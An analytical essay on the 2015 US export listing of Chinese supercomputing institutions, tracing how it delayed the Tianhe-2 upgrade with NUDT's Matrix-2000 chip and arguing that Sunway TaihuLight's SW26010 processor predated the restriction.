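# The 2015 US export restriction on Chinese supercomputing centers and the Sunway TaihuLight

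## What the United States restricted in 2015

In February 2015 the US Department of Commerce added four Chinese institutions to its Entity List, a list of foreign organizations to which companies may ship controlled US goods only under license. They were the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university in Changsha, and the national supercomputing centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. NUDT had built Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer, with Intel processors, and US restrictions kept Intel from supplying the chips for the machine's planned upgrade. In June 2016 a different Chinese team took first place with Sunway TaihuLight, which used Chinese-designed processors. Commentators often cite the two events together as proof that export controls speed up indigenization, the replacement of imported technology with technology designed or made at home.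 Testing that claim requires knowing what the department restricted, for which buyers, and from what date.

Engineers rate supercomputers in petaflops. One petaflop is a thousand trillion arithmetic operations on decimal numbers per second, and a thousand petaflops make an exaflop. Peak performance is the speed a machine would reach if every arithmetic unit were busy on every clock cycle, which does not happen in practice. The Linpack benchmark measures how fast a machine solves a large system of linear equations, and its results determine the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest publicly reported supercomputers. The same computers reach only a small share of their peak on another benchmark, HPCG, where the main limit is how fast data moves through the machine. Many large systems rely on accelerators, chips that do most of the arithmetic under the direction of a general-purpose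 host processor.

### Chinese supercomputing in 2014

Three state-backed teams built China's leading supercomputers. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) made the Tianhe line, the National Research Center of Parallel Computer Engineering and Technology and its partners (the Sunway team) made the Sunway line, and the company Sugon made the Dawning line. Six national supercomputing centers housed the machines. According to a conference presentation by NUDT (2015), the centers at Tianjin, Changsha and Guangzhou had Tianhe systems, those at Jinan and Wuxi had Sunway systems, and the one at Shenzhen had a Dawning system.

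Much of the money came from the 863 Program, a state research program named for its start date, March 1986. *China's HPC development in the next 5 years* (Depei Qian, 2016) lists two 100-petaflop systems under the program's supercomputing project for 2011 to 2016: Tianhe-2 and Sunway TaihuLight. Outsiders knew of a two-machine goal well before the US listing, though accounts differed. *The Tianhe-2 Supercomputer* (Brian Tsay, 2013), an analysis for the University of California, cites two presentations from April 2012. In one, a Chinese Academy of Sciences researcher described a goal of at least one machine of 50 to 100 petaflops. In the other, David Kahaner of the Asian Technology Information Program described two 100-petaflop systems, one for Guangzhou and one for Chongqing, with local governments matching the 863 funds. The second machine eventually went to Wuxi instead of Chongqing.

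NUDT delivered the first phase of Tianhe-2 in May 2013, and the machine entered the TOP500 at number one that June, two years ahead of its expected deployment, according to TOP500's *June 2013* (2013). It had 16,000 nodes, each with two Intel Xeon host processors and three Intel Xeon Phi accelerators, for a total of 32,000 Xeons and 48,000 Xeon Phis. Its peak performance was 54.9 petaflops, and its Linpack result was 33.9 petaflops, about 62 percent of peak.

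NUDT had designed much of the rest. TOP500's *Highlights* (2013) credits Chinese developers with the interconnect (the network that joins the nodes), the operating system, the software tools and the front-end processors. But the front-end processors only passed users' jobs to the compute nodes and, as Tsay pointed out, added nothing to the machine's computing power. All of the speed that put Tianhe-2 at the top of the ranking came from American chips. Its predecessor Tianhe-1A, number one in November 2010, had also depended on US suppliers, using Intel Xeons and Nvidia accelerators.

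### How the Entity List works

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, first published the Entity List in February 1997 to warn exporters about foreign organizations that might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction programs. The grounds for listing later grew to include any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, according to the bureau's *Entity List FAQs* (2016).

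A listing adds a license requirement to the rules that already govern a product. It does not in itself ban exports, but it can require a license for goods that an exporter could otherwise ship freely to the same country. Each entry specifies which items need a license and how the bureau will judge applications. The widest requirement covers all items "subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations, which include most commercial goods, software and technology of US origin, even ordinary ones. License exceptions, which let exporters make certain shipments without applying for a license, are almost entirely unavailable.

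The requirement applies whenever a listed organization is the purchaser, intermediate consignee, ultimate consignee or end-user in a transaction, so selling through a middleman does not avoid it.

The interagency End-User Review Committee decides which organizations go on the list. The Commerce Department chairs it, and the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury are also members. Adding an organization takes a majority vote, but removing it or changing its entry takes a unanimous one, so any one department can keep an organization on the list. These voting rules still applied in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations.

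### The rule of February 18, 2015

The 2015 listing was part of a Bureau of Industry and Security rule, *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), that added eleven parties. Four were NUDT and the three supercomputing centers. The other seven, in Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates, were listed for supporting the militant Haqqani Network and other extremist organizations.

The bureau gave two reasons for the Chinese entries. NUDT had used US-origin "multicores, boards, and (co)processors" to produce Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, which were located at the three centers, and the two machines "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". In the export regulations, that phrase covers the "design, development or fabrication" of nuclear weapons, according to MyJoyOnline's *Intel hit by supercomputer chip ban*. Tsay noted that the United States itself runs computer simulations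 in place of nuclear tests, to evaluate the explosives in its weapons and predict how components age.

The committee needed only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that an organization had been involved in activities contrary to US interests or posed a significant risk of becoming involved. The bureau did not publish the facts behind its belief about nuclear work, and outsiders have had no way to check it.

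For all four Chinese institutions, the rule required a license for every item subject to the regulations and allowed no license exceptions. The bureau promised to consider applications for NUDT and the centers case by case, a milder policy than the presumption of denial that the other seven parties faced. Press accounts tended to miss this difference. Xinhua's *Experts blast US for blocking supercomputer tech exports to China* (2015) repeated a Wall Street Journal report that such licenses are "usually subject to a policy of denial". That phrase appears in the rule, but in a background passage about the Entity List in general. Formally, an exporter with a harmless product could still get a license. This probably meant little for high-end processors, because the department refused the one application known from the public record.

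### From the notice to Intel to the news reports

Intel filed that application because the Commerce Department had informed it in August 2014, six months before the listing, that it needed a license to ship Xeon and Xeon Phi parts for "specific previously disclosed supercomputer projects" with Inspur. Inspur, a Chinese server company, was NUDT's partner on Tianhe-2. The department denied the license. Intel gave this account in a statement to The Register's *US govt bans Intel from selling chips to China's supercomputer boffins*, but did not say when the department denied the license.

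The department could impose this restriction without using the Entity List. Under the bureau's guidance, an exporter must seek a license if it has been informed that an item will go into a nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons program, whether or not the buyer is on any list. The August notice was probably an order of this kind, but the notice is not public.

The embargo affected the Chinese side within weeks. Lu Yutong, deputy chief designer of Tianhe-2, told Scientific Computing World in *An open invitation to work on the worlds fastest computer* that the Chinese authorities learned of the embargo when Intel stopped its support services, around the end of September and beginning of October 2014. Intel's engineers also stopped helping NUDT with stability problems in the first-generation Xeon Phi.

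An official signed the listing rule on February 12, 2015, and it took effect on publication six days later. The bureau skipped the usual period of public comment, arguing that advance notice would give the parties an incentive to speed up their purchases or set up aliases. NUDT, however, had already known for more than four months that its supply of Intel accelerators was at risk. The February rule broadened the restriction. The August notice had concerned one company's shipments for particular projects, while the listing applied to any US-regulated goods the four institutions might buy, from any supplier. *U.S. Blocks Intel From Supplying Chips for Chinese Supercomputers* (Burt, 2015) reported that it applied to Nvidia as well.

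The rule seems to have drawn little press attention until April. The trade site VR World ran a story on April 7, which the organizers of the TOP500 supercomputer ranking reposted as *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China* (2015). By the evening of April 8, Cavalotti had posted a link to it on a mailing list for builders of computing clusters, in *US bans Intel Xeon exports to China's Supercomputer centers* (2015). Intel confirmed the license denial to reporters over the next two days.

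This is why many accounts date the restriction to April 2015. *High performance computing in US-China relations* (2015), a briefing by the consultancy Thesigers, states that the Commerce Department stopped Intel's exports in April on the basis of the February rule. MyJoyOnline's report treats the listing and the refusal of Intel's license as one decision, although the rule does not name Intel. The date matters for arguments about cause and effect. A Chinese project that began in December 2014, for example, would predate a restriction imposed in April 2015 but could be a response to one imposed in August 2014.

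### Buyers outside the listing

The rule covered only four Chinese buyers. CIO's *US blocks Intel from selling Xeon chips to Chinese supercomputer projects* noted that Inspur, the customer in Intel's refused application, was not among them. Neither was Sugon. In July 2015, a Sugon vice president told Scientific Computing World that the company focused on Intel and AMD chips for its commercial business and that Chinese-designed processors went into "national strategic projects".

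The committee listed the three national supercomputing centers with Tianhe machines. It did not list the other three, in Jinan, Shenzhen and Wuxi, or the Sunway team. The organizations that built and hosted TaihuLight therefore faced no Entity List restriction in 2015 or 2016, although the general controls on exports for weapons programs still applied to them. The Commerce Department later added Sugon and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology to the list, in June 2019, according to Winston & Strawn's *Five Chinese Entities Involved with Supercomputers Placed on Entity List*. Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021) describes further listings in April 2021.

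Some observers thought even the four institutions could get around the rule. Lucian Armasu noted in *U.S. Government Restricting Supercomputer Chip Exports To China* that Tianhe-2 used mainstream server chips, and he found it hard to believe that China could not buy them some other way. The Register suggested using a shell company. That would have been illegal, because the regulations forbid acting as a front for a listed organization, but scale was probably the bigger obstacle. Tianhe-2 held 48,000 accelerators, and an order close to that size for the best-known supercomputer in the world would have been hard to hide from Intel. A shell company also could not have provided Intel's engineering support.

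### The Chinese replies

Lu rejected the nuclear allegation. "Our focus is basic science and technology research," she told Scientific Computing World, and she described NUDT as very open. As evidence, she cited a May 2014 memorandum that gave the Hartree Centre, a British research establishment, access to Tianhe-2. She conceded that the university's name could be a sensitive subject.

Her examples show that the machine did civilian work, which the US government had not disputed, but they cannot rule out that it also did military work. Tsay had argued in 2013 that NUDT's role made national security applications likely, since the university answers to both the Ministry of National Defense and the Ministry of Education. One of the simulations Lu presented in July 2015 modeled supersonic combustion in a scramjet, a type of engine that can be used in both aircraft and missiles. None of this is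 direct evidence about nuclear weapons work, and the public record on that question consists of an assertion and a denial.

On July 31, 2015, China's commerce ministry and customs administration announced their own export controls on high-performance computers and certain drones, effective August 15. China Daily's *Super computer exports restricted* (2015) called the measure a ban and put the threshold for computers at 8 teraflops, or 0.008 petaflops. Xinhua's *China restricts drone, high-performance computer exports* (2015) described a milder rule that required companies to register with the authorities and obtain a license before exporting. China Daily also presented the restrictions as China's first on such products, although the announcement replaced a "computer" section in an existing catalogue of licensed dual-use goods, according to USITO's *China Announces Export Controls for High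 Performance Computers* (2015).

Thesigers read the measure as retaliation for the US listing. The timing allows it, but the official explanation did not mention the United States. Park (2015) reported in *China restricts drone, supercomputer exports to protect national security* that a commerce ministry spokesman spoke of a safe trade environment, the healthy development of the industries and international obligations. The measure also covered drones, which suggests a wider purpose. Thesigers further claimed that Tianhe-2 was the only Chinese machine above the threshold of 8 teraflops, which is wrong by a large margin. Three of Tianhe-2's 16,000 nodes would together exceed that speed, and according to Qian's list, the Dawning 4000A had passed it in 2004.

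## The blocked Tianhe-2 upgrade and its Chinese replacement

The listing directly affected Tianhe-2, which was unfinished. In 2013 NUDT had delivered only the first phase to the supercomputing center in Guangzhou. In *Introduction to National Supercomputing Centre in Guangzhou and Opportunities for International Collaboration*, Yuan (2015) wrote that the center aimed for a peak performance above 100 petaflops, nearly twice the first phase's 54.9.

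### The plan for an Intel upgrade

Most of the extra speed was to come from new accelerators. The original ones were first-generation Intel Xeon Phis, code-named Knights Corner, each with a peak of about 1 teraflop. Feldman (2017) reported in *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops* that NUDT planned to replace them with the second generation, Knights Landing. WikiChip's *Matrix-2000*, an encyclopedia entry, puts the upgraded system's planned peak above 110 petaflops.

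The VR World story that TOP500 reposted in April 2015 described a different plan, to double the machine's size that year with more of the same Intel chips. This is less plausible, because doubling the old hardware would have roughly doubled the power consumption of 17.8 megawatts, and later accounts agree that the upgrade was to use Knights Landing chips.

Sources also disagree about the deadline. The Next Platform's *China Intercepts U.S. Restrictions with Homegrown Supercomputer Chips*, a trade-press report from July 2015, gives the end of 2015, while TOP500's *China Will Deploy Exascale Prototype This Year* gives 2016. Computerworld predicted a delay when news of the listing broke in April 2015, and the Guangzhou center declined to comment.

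### Lu Yutong's announcement in July 2015

Three months later, Tianhe-2 designer Lu Yutong announced at the International Supercomputing Conference in Frankfurt that NUDT would upgrade the machine with its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000, instead. The upgraded machine, Tianhe-2A, would be ready within the next year rather than by the end of 2015.

The Next Platform took the short schedule as a sign that NUDT had been developing the chip for some time. In a follow-up article, it argued that NUDT had already developed and tested the chips, and had probably made some for trial systems. Lu had told the audience that NUDT had worked for several years with signal processors, the family of chips on which the design was based.

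But this inference depended on a schedule that NUDT then missed by more than a year. By September 2016, Jack Dongarra, a University of Tennessee computer scientist who helps compile the TOP500, was giving the date as 2017 in a slide presentation on Chinese supercomputing.

The other evidence is mixed. WikiChip says that NUDT was planning the Matrix-2000 before the ban and sped up its development afterwards, but cites no source. The arithmetic speed Lu gave in 2015 matches that of the finished chip. In a September 2017 report, quoted at length in HPCwire (2017), Dongarra wrote that NUDT had realized most of what Lu's slide had shown.

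The cores, however, seem to have changed. In 2015, The Next Platform described cores with "VLIW capabilities", meaning that one long instruction can contain several operations, as is common in signal processors. Dongarra described a simpler core that takes instructions in order, with added vector units. The Japanese supercomputing researcher Satoshi Matsuoka, cited in insideHPC's *China Upgrading Milky Way 2 Supercomputer to 95 Petaflops* (2017), put the time from design to finished circuit board at a little over two years. Counting back from September 2017, that work began around mid-2015.

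NUDT therefore probably had relevant experience and at least an early design by the time of Lu's announcement, but not a chip close to production. It could have started that design after the US restriction. NUDT had known since the autumn of 2014 that Intel's support had stopped, which left about nine months for design work before the Frankfurt conference.

### The Matrix-2000

A digital signal processor is a chip built to perform the same arithmetic on long streams of data, such as the output of a radar receiver. Scientific simulations also repeat simple arithmetic many times, but they usually need 64-bit numbers. The Next Platform noted that earlier signal processors proposed for supercomputers handled only 32-bit numbers. The Matrix-2000 handles both sizes, and Feldman described it as a signal-processing chip "tweaked for more general-purpose computation".

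By 2017 some observers doubted even NUDT's description of the chip as a signal processor. Matsuoka passed on a rumor that its cores derived from ARM designs, the family used in most phones, and The Next Platform's *China Arms Upgraded Tianhe-2A Hybrid Supercomputer* (2017) questioned why NUDT had used the term at all.

The chip has 128 cores in four groups of 32. Each core contains two vector units, and each unit works on 256 bits at a time, or four 64-bit numbers. Counting one multiplication and one addition for every number, a core performs 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 operations per clock cycle. At 1.2 billion cycles per second, the peak speed of the whole chip is

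128 cores × 16 operations × 1.2 billion cycles = 2.4576 teraflops.

This is about two and a half times the speed of the Intel accelerator it replaced. Dongarra put the Matrix-2000 at about the same level as Knights Landing, the chip NUDT could not buy, while WikiChip calls the Matrix-2000 "not nearly as powerful". *Intel Takes on NVIDIA with Knights Landing Launch* (Feldman, 2016) lists peaks from just under 2.7 teraflops for the slowest Knights Landing model to nearly 3.5 for the fastest, so the Chinese chip's peak speed was about 9 to 30 percent lower.

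The gap in memory bandwidth was wider. NUDT had intended to use high-bandwidth memory, which sits close to the processor, but the finished chip used ordinary DDR4 server memory. The chip could move about 154 gigabytes per second to and from memory, according to WikiChip, compared with 490 for the fast memory inside Knights Landing. This difference has little effect on Linpack but a large effect on data-heavy programs such as HPCG.

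The table compares NUDT's targets of July 2015, most of them as reported by The Next Platform, with what it delivered.

| | Target in July 2015 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed of one chip | about 2.4 teraflops | 2.46 teraflops |
| Power use of one chip | about 200 watts | up to 240 watts |
| Accelerator memory | 32 or 64 gigabytes, high-bandwidth | DDR4 |
| Peak speed of Tianhe-2A | over 100 petaflops | 94.97 petaflops (September 2017), 100.7 (June 2018) |
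| Completion | 2016 | 2018 |

The Matrix-2000 is good evidence of Chinese chip design but weaker evidence of Chinese chip manufacturing, because where the chip was made is less certain than who designed it. "They claim it was fabbed in China," Dongarra told HPCwire, adding that NUDT did not want the manufacturing process disclosed.

### From Tianhe-2 to Tianhe-2A

NUDT presented the upgraded machine at a conference in Guangzhou in September 2017, when the work was about a quarter done. The plan was for 17,792 nodes, up from 16,000, each with two Matrix-2000 accelerators and two Intel Xeon host processors of the type Tianhe-2 already used. That makes 35,584 chips of each kind. A Xeon of this type has a peak of about 0.211 teraflops, so the total is

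- Matrix-2000: 35,584 × 2.4576 teraflops = 87.45 petaflops
- Intel Xeon: 35,584 × 0.2112 teraflops = 7.52 petaflops
- Together: 94.97 petaflops

The Chinese chips account for about 92 percent of this. In the 2013 machine, American chips had supplied all of it. NUDT also increased the main memory from 1.4 to 3.4 petabytes and made its own interconnect 40 percent faster.

The finished machine reached 61.4 petaflops on Linpack, up from 33.9, while its power consumption rose by less than 4 percent, according to TOP500 (2018). It still fell from second to fourth place in the June 2018 ranking because two new American machines overtook it. The Next Platform (2018) reported a peak of 100.7 petaflops, somewhat above the previous September's figure. My guess is that the accelerators ran at about 1.28 gigahertz instead of 1.2, which would explain the difference.

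Tianhe-2A achieved 61 percent of its peak on Linpack, almost the same as the 61.7 percent reached with the Intel accelerators. This suggests that NUDT's chips and software worked well together on at least one demanding program. Linpack is a limited test because engineers tune machines specifically for it, and users still had to adapt their own programs to the new accelerator. Xeon Phi was x86-compatible and had mature development tools from Intel. For the Matrix-2000, NUDT had to write the software that let programs use OpenMP and OpenCL, two common standards for parallel computing.

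The upgrade raised Tianhe-2's theoretical peak energy efficiency from about 3.1 to 5.3 gigaflops (billion operations per second) per watt. The Next Platform's 2017 article gives a larger increase, from 1.9 to 5.3, because it compares the Linpack result before the upgrade with the theoretical peak after it.

The substitution was also incomplete. The Intel hosts supplied only 8 percent of the peak speed, but every node needed them to direct the accelerators. "For now it's just an accelerator," Lu told Scientific Computing World in July 2015, and she expected the next generation of the system to use a domestic host processor as well. In his 2016 slides, Dongarra anticipated a Chinese ARM processor in Tianhe-2A itself, but this did not happen. The upgraded machine used 3,584 more Xeons than the 32,000 in the original. The origin of the additional Xeons is unclear, but NUDT could have bought them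 before the restriction.

In June 2018 Tianhe-2A was the only machine in the TOP500 with Matrix-2000 chips. NUDT went on to develop a successor, the Matrix-3000, and *Programming Bare-Metal Accelerators with Heterogeneous Threading Models* (2022) describes programming tools for it. Tianhe-2A no longer appears in the June 2026 ranking by Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), although its Linpack result would still have put it in 46th place. The center has probably retired it, or at least withdrawn it from the list.

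### How long the restriction delayed the upgrade

The upgrade was more than two years late. NUDT had planned to finish by the end of 2015, but TOP500 dated the completed replacement of the accelerators to 2018 in the notes on its November 2018 list. Not all of this delay was due to the US government, because Intel's chip was also late.

In June 2014, Intel (2014) scheduled Knights Landing for systems in the second half of 2015. In July 2015 it still expected commercial deployment that year, according to *Intel “Knights Landing” Xeon Phi & Omni-Path 100 @ ISC 2015* (Smith, 2015). *Intel @ SC15* (Smith, 2015) reported that by November only early customers were receiving the chip and Intel had moved general availability to the first quarter of 2016. Intel missed that date too, and Feldman did not report volume shipments until June 21, 2016, with the fastest model due in September.

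If NUDT had kept Tianhe-2's 32,000 Xeons, it would have needed between 27,000 and 35,000 Knights Landing chips, depending on the model, to reach 100 petaflops. Cori, a US Department of Energy supercomputer and one of the first big Knights Landing installations, was to receive just over 9,300 during 2016, according to *The Knights Landing Effect* (Feldman, 2016). NUDT therefore could not have finished the upgrade by the end of 2015, even with an export license, unless it had used the older chips.

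Late 2016 or early 2017 is a more realistic date for an Intel-based Tianhe-2A. Early access to the chips could have brought that date forward, since Intel had supplied some customers for six months before the general launch, according to AIwire's *Intel Launches ‘Knights Landing’ Phi for Machine Learning, HPC* (2016). On these assumptions, the restriction delayed the project by roughly one to two years.

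Dongarra's estimate that NUDT took "about two years" to replace the Intel part covers only the time needed to develop the chip and its software after the embargo. He called the result impressive. Nearly three years passed between the autumn of 2014, when the Chinese side learned of the embargo, and the September 2017 presentation, by which time NUDT had installed only a quarter of the upgrade.

In the meantime, Tianhe-2 kept running in Guangzhou with its original accelerators and remained first in the TOP500 until June 2016, when TaihuLight overtook it. But the center lost the chance to have the first machine with a peak above 100 petaflops.

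## How and when Sunway TaihuLight was built

Sunway TaihuLight was the first machine to pass that mark, taking first place in the TOP500 in June 2016 with a peak of 125.4 petaflops. It stood in the national supercomputing center in Wuxi, one of the three centers not included in the 2015 listing. The project cost about $270 million, including research and development, according to The Next Platform's *A Look Inside China’s Chart-Topping New Supercomputer*. All of the machine's computing power came from 40,960 Chinese-designed SW26010 processors.

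The Sunway team's own publications show that it began designing that processor before August 2014, when the Commerce Department sent its notice to Intel, so the US restriction did not prompt the design.

### The ShenWei processors and BlueLight

The team's ShenWei line of processors started with a single-core chip in 2006. The third generation, the SW1600, had 16 cores. In 2011 the team used 8,704 of these chips to build the Sunway BlueLight supercomputer for the national center in Jinan. TechCentral.ie's *China’s newest supercomputer uses homegrown chips* (2011) credits the SW1600 to the National High Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center in Shanghai.

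BlueLight reached 0.8 petaflops on Linpack out of a peak of 1.07 and ranked 14th in the world in November 2011, according to TOP500's *National Supercomputing Center in Jinan*. It went into regular service in January 2012 after a three-month trial. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Sunway BlueLight Supercomputer in Operation* (2012), the machine made China the third country able to produce a supercomputer with domestic processors, after the United States and Japan.

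The SW26010's designers, Hu, Ke and colleagues (2021), confirm in *Shenwei-26010* that it builds on the SW1600. BlueLight's peak works out to eight operations per core per clock cycle, the same as for a computing core in the SW26010. The SW26010 was about 25 times as fast as the SW1600 in BlueLight, mainly because it had 260 cores instead of 16.

### The design papers of 2013 to 2015

*Cooperative Computing Techniques for a Deeply Fused and Heterogeneous Many-Core Processor Architecture* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2015) describes a processor with 256 small computing cores and four management cores. The journal received the paper on November 13, 2013, nine months before the notice to Intel. It received a revised version on October 7, 2014, and published the paper in January 2015, a month before the listing.

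The designers had tested the whole chip on a prototype made of 374 programmable chips, whose circuits engineers can reconfigure to imitate another processor. The prototype ran at only 2.6 megahertz, but it reproduced the planned design cycle by cycle. The designers had also finished the physical design of a test chip for a 40-nanometer manufacturing process but had not yet sent it to a factory.

The published text does not show which of these results were already in the 2013 version. Some of the material is probably newer, because the paper acknowledges an 863 Program grant whose number begins with 2014. But the paper was revised only a week or so after the Chinese side learned of the embargo. Nobody could have designed a 260-core processor and built a 374-chip prototype in that time, or even in the two months between August and the revision.

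Two days after that revision, another journal received a Chinese-language paper with the same lead author, *一种面向高性能计算的自主众核处理器结构* ("A homegrown many-core processor architecture for high-performance computing") (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2015). It reports a finished prototype design with a peak above 1 teraflop and describes the architecture as the work of many years. According to the English abstract, the prototype chip reached this speed "during experimental tests", but the Chinese text mentions only a completed design and checks on programmable chips, so a working processor may not have existed yet.

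Both papers acknowledge the same two state grants, one from the 863 Program and one from HeGaoJi, a national program for core electronic components, high-end chips and basic software. The HeGaoJi grant number begins with 2013, which suggests that the government was funding the work before the 2015 restriction.

These papers describe the direct forerunner of the SW26010. Fu, Liao and colleagues (2016), in *The Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer*, the main published description of the machine, cite the first of them for the processor's general architecture. The number and arrangement of the cores are the same. Other features changed before production:

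| | Design in the first paper | SW26010 |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 1 GHz | 1.45 GHz |
| Operations per computing core and cycle | about 4 | 8 |
| Peak speed of one chip | 1 teraflop | 3.06 teraflops |
| Local memory per computing core | 32 kilobytes | 64 kilobytes |
| Memory bandwidth | 102.4 gigabytes per second | 136.5 gigabytes per second |
| Manufacturing process | 40 nanometers | 28 nanometers |

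The design did have an American model, the Alpha processor line from the US company Digital Equipment. Zheng and colleagues call its instruction set, the commands the processor can execute, "Alpha-like". Jack Dongarra, relying on answers from the Wuxi center, told The Next Platform that the SW26010 was not an Alpha variant. Both statements can be true if the team wrote its own instruction set along the lines of Alpha.

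### What the team could still have hurried

In a paper submitted in May 2016, Fu and colleagues wrote that programmers had started work on a pilot system "around a year ago". They did not specify which version of the chip it contained. The full machine came online in the spring of 2016.

| Date | Step | Relative to the notice to Intel (August 2014) | Relative to the listing (February 2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
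| September 2011 | Installation of BlueLight | 3 years before | almost 3½ years before |
| November 2013 | Submission of the first design paper | 9 months before | 15 months before |
| October 2014 | Revision of the first paper, submission of the second | 2 months after | 4 months before |
| About mid-2015 | Pilot system in use | about 10 months after | about 4 months after |
| Spring 2016 | TaihuLight online | about 20 months after | about 14 months after |

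The restriction therefore came too late to have prompted the project, but it could have affected the final stages. Between the design papers and the finished machine, the team tripled the chip's speed, moved it to a newer manufacturing process, obtained more than 40,000 working processors and wrote much of the software. The team may have planned all of this before August 2014, since the papers describe a test chip and the production version could have been in development at the same time.

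NSA-DOE's *U.S. Leadership in High Performance Computing (HPC)* (2016) states that TaihuLight came online six months ahead of schedule. The report came out of a September 2016 meeting at which about 60 specialists from US government, industry and universities assessed the machine. It gives neither the original launch date nor a reason for the early launch. Since TaihuLight came online in the spring of 2016, the original date would have been that autumn, still within the 863 Program's plan for 2011 to 2016. If the schedule was set before the restriction, and the restriction was the only reason for the faster pace, then the restriction led China to finish six months early a machine it was going to build anyway.

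Dongarra told SC16 (2016), the blog of a supercomputing conference, that TaihuLight was also larger than the roughly 100 petaflops outsiders had expected. The extra 25 petaflops could reflect a late decision to build a bigger machine, or a chip that turned out faster than planned. In *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, Feldman (2016) concluded that the embargo "probably didn't impact the TaihuLight timeline", because the machine was already due to get the new ShenWei chips.

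### How the SW26010 works

The SW26010 consists of four identical core groups. Each has one management core, 64 computing cores in an eight-by-eight grid, and a controller for 8 gigabytes of main memory. The management core is a full general-purpose core that runs the operating system and the parts of a program that cannot be split up. The computing cores do most of the arithmetic but lack some functions of a full core, such as handling interrupts.

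TaihuLight's chip combines a host processor and an accelerator that share the same memory, so the system, unlike Tianhe-2A, needed no Intel processors.

Most processors have data caches, which automatically keep copies of recently used data close to the core. Each computing core in the SW26010 instead has a 64-kilobyte scratchpad memory, and the programmer must specify which data to copy from main memory and when to copy them and write the results back. This saves circuitry and avoids unnecessary transfers, but it makes programming harder. Software can make the scratchpad act as a cache, though Fu and colleagues found this too slow for most purposes.

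The computing cores can also send data across the grid directly between their registers, the small storage slots that hold the numbers a core is working on, without passing it through main memory or either scratchpad. On the prototype, a 16-byte message took 7 to 36 clock cycles, depending on the communication pattern.

Matrix multiplication, the main operation in Linpack, uses all of these features. In the version that Zheng and colleagues tested, a core group worked as follows:

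1. The 64 cores copy blocks of three matrices from main memory into their scratchpads: two to multiply, and a third from which to subtract the product.
2. Eight cores broadcast their parts of the first matrix along their rows, and eight broadcast their parts of the second matrix along their columns.
3. Every core multiplies the numbers it receives and subtracts the products from its own block of the third matrix.
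4. Other cores take over the broadcasting, and the group repeats the process until it has completed eight rounds.
5. The cores write the result back to main memory.

The cores share the data they fetch through register communication, so the group reads only one eighth as much from main memory as it otherwise would. The prototype reached 94 percent of its peak on this task.

The peak speed of the finished chip follows from its core counts. A computing core works on four 64-bit numbers at a time and so performs eight operations per cycle, counted in the same way as for the Matrix-2000. A management core performs 16. At 1.45 billion cycles per second, the total is

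- One chip: (256 × 8 + 4 × 16) operations × 1.45 billion cycles = 3.06 teraflops
- TaihuLight: 3.06 teraflops × 40,960 chips = 125.4 petaflops

### Fast arithmetic and slow memory

TaihuLight reached 93 petaflops on Linpack, which was 74 percent of its peak and 2.75 times Tianhe-2's result. NSA-DOE noted that this speed was well above the combined speed of the US Department of Energy's machines. TaihuLight drew 15.4 megawatts during the test, less than Tianhe-2's 17.8. According to TOP500, its efficiency of 6.05 gigaflops per watt put it third on the Green500, which ranks supercomputers by energy efficiency.

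TaihuLight reached only 0.37 petaflops on the HPCG benchmark, or 0.3 percent of its peak. It ranked third on the June 2016 HPCG list, behind Tianhe-2 with 0.58 petaflops and Japan's K computer with 0.55 (HPCG, 2016). The K computer placed higher even though it was five years old and its Linpack result was about one ninth of TaihuLight's.

The main reason is limited memory bandwidth. Each SW26010 can perform 3,062 billion operations per second but can move only 136.5 billion bytes per second to and from memory. To run at full speed, it must perform about 22 operations for every byte it fetches, or about 180 for every 64-bit number. Rupp, a computational scientist, put the number of operations per byte at about 10 for Intel's Xeon processors and Nvidia's P100 accelerator, and 8 for Knights Landing with its fast memory. For the Matrix-2000 in Tianhe-2A, the figure is 16.

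HPCG performs far fewer operations per byte of data. Much of it consists of multiplying a sparse matrix (mostly zeros) by a vector. Each nonzero entry typically takes up 12 bytes, 8 for its value and 4 for its position, and the program uses it for only one multiplication and one addition. At this rate, the memory of a SW26010 can supply enough data for about 23 gigaflops, less than 1 percent of the chip's peak. TaihuLight reached only about 40 percent of this rough limit. NSA-DOE attributes the low performance to the network between the chips as well as the slow memory.

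The designers knew about the imbalance. Their first paper compared the chip with an Intel Xeon and an Nvidia accelerator, and theirs had the highest peak speed but the least memory bandwidth relative to that speed. The ratio of peak speed to bandwidth was then about 10 operations per byte. It more than doubled in the final version because the team tripled the chip's arithmetic speed but raised its memory bandwidth by only a third.

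In *An uninformed perspective on TaihuLight's design*, Lockwood (2016) pointed out that the chip had neither of the faster memory types that kept other many-core processors supplied with data. It used DDR3, an older standard than the DDR4 in the Matrix-2000. The team has not publicly explained this choice. Possible reasons include cost, power consumption and a shortage of time. Feldman noted that a more reasonable amount of memory would have made the machine less energy-efficient.

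### Scientific use

A machine with this profile could have been useful for little except Linpack. The best evidence against that is the Gordon Bell Prize, which the Association for Computing Machinery awards each year for achievements in high-performance computing. Three of the six finalists in 2016 were programs on TaihuLight, and no Chinese team had been a finalist before. Their sustained speeds in mid-2016 varied widely:

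- 39.7 petaflops (32 percent of peak) for a simulation of how the microscopic structure of materials coarsens
- 30.7 petaflops (25 percent) for a model of ocean waves
- 1.5 petaflops (1.2 percent) for a model of the atmosphere

The atmospheric model won after its developers raised its speed to 7.95 petaflops. In 2017 another TaihuLight team won the prize with a simulation of the 1976 Tangshan earthquake that ran at 18.9 petaflops, or 15 percent of peak. To work around the slow memory, that team exchanged data between cores through the registers and compressed data during the run, which doubled the size of the largest problem the machine could handle.

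NSA-DOE concluded that TaihuLight was "not a stunt". The participants had some incentive to rate it highly, since they were asking for a surge in US funding, but the prizes support their view. The prizes are weaker evidence of the machine's usefulness to ordinary users, who cannot spend months rewriting a program for it.

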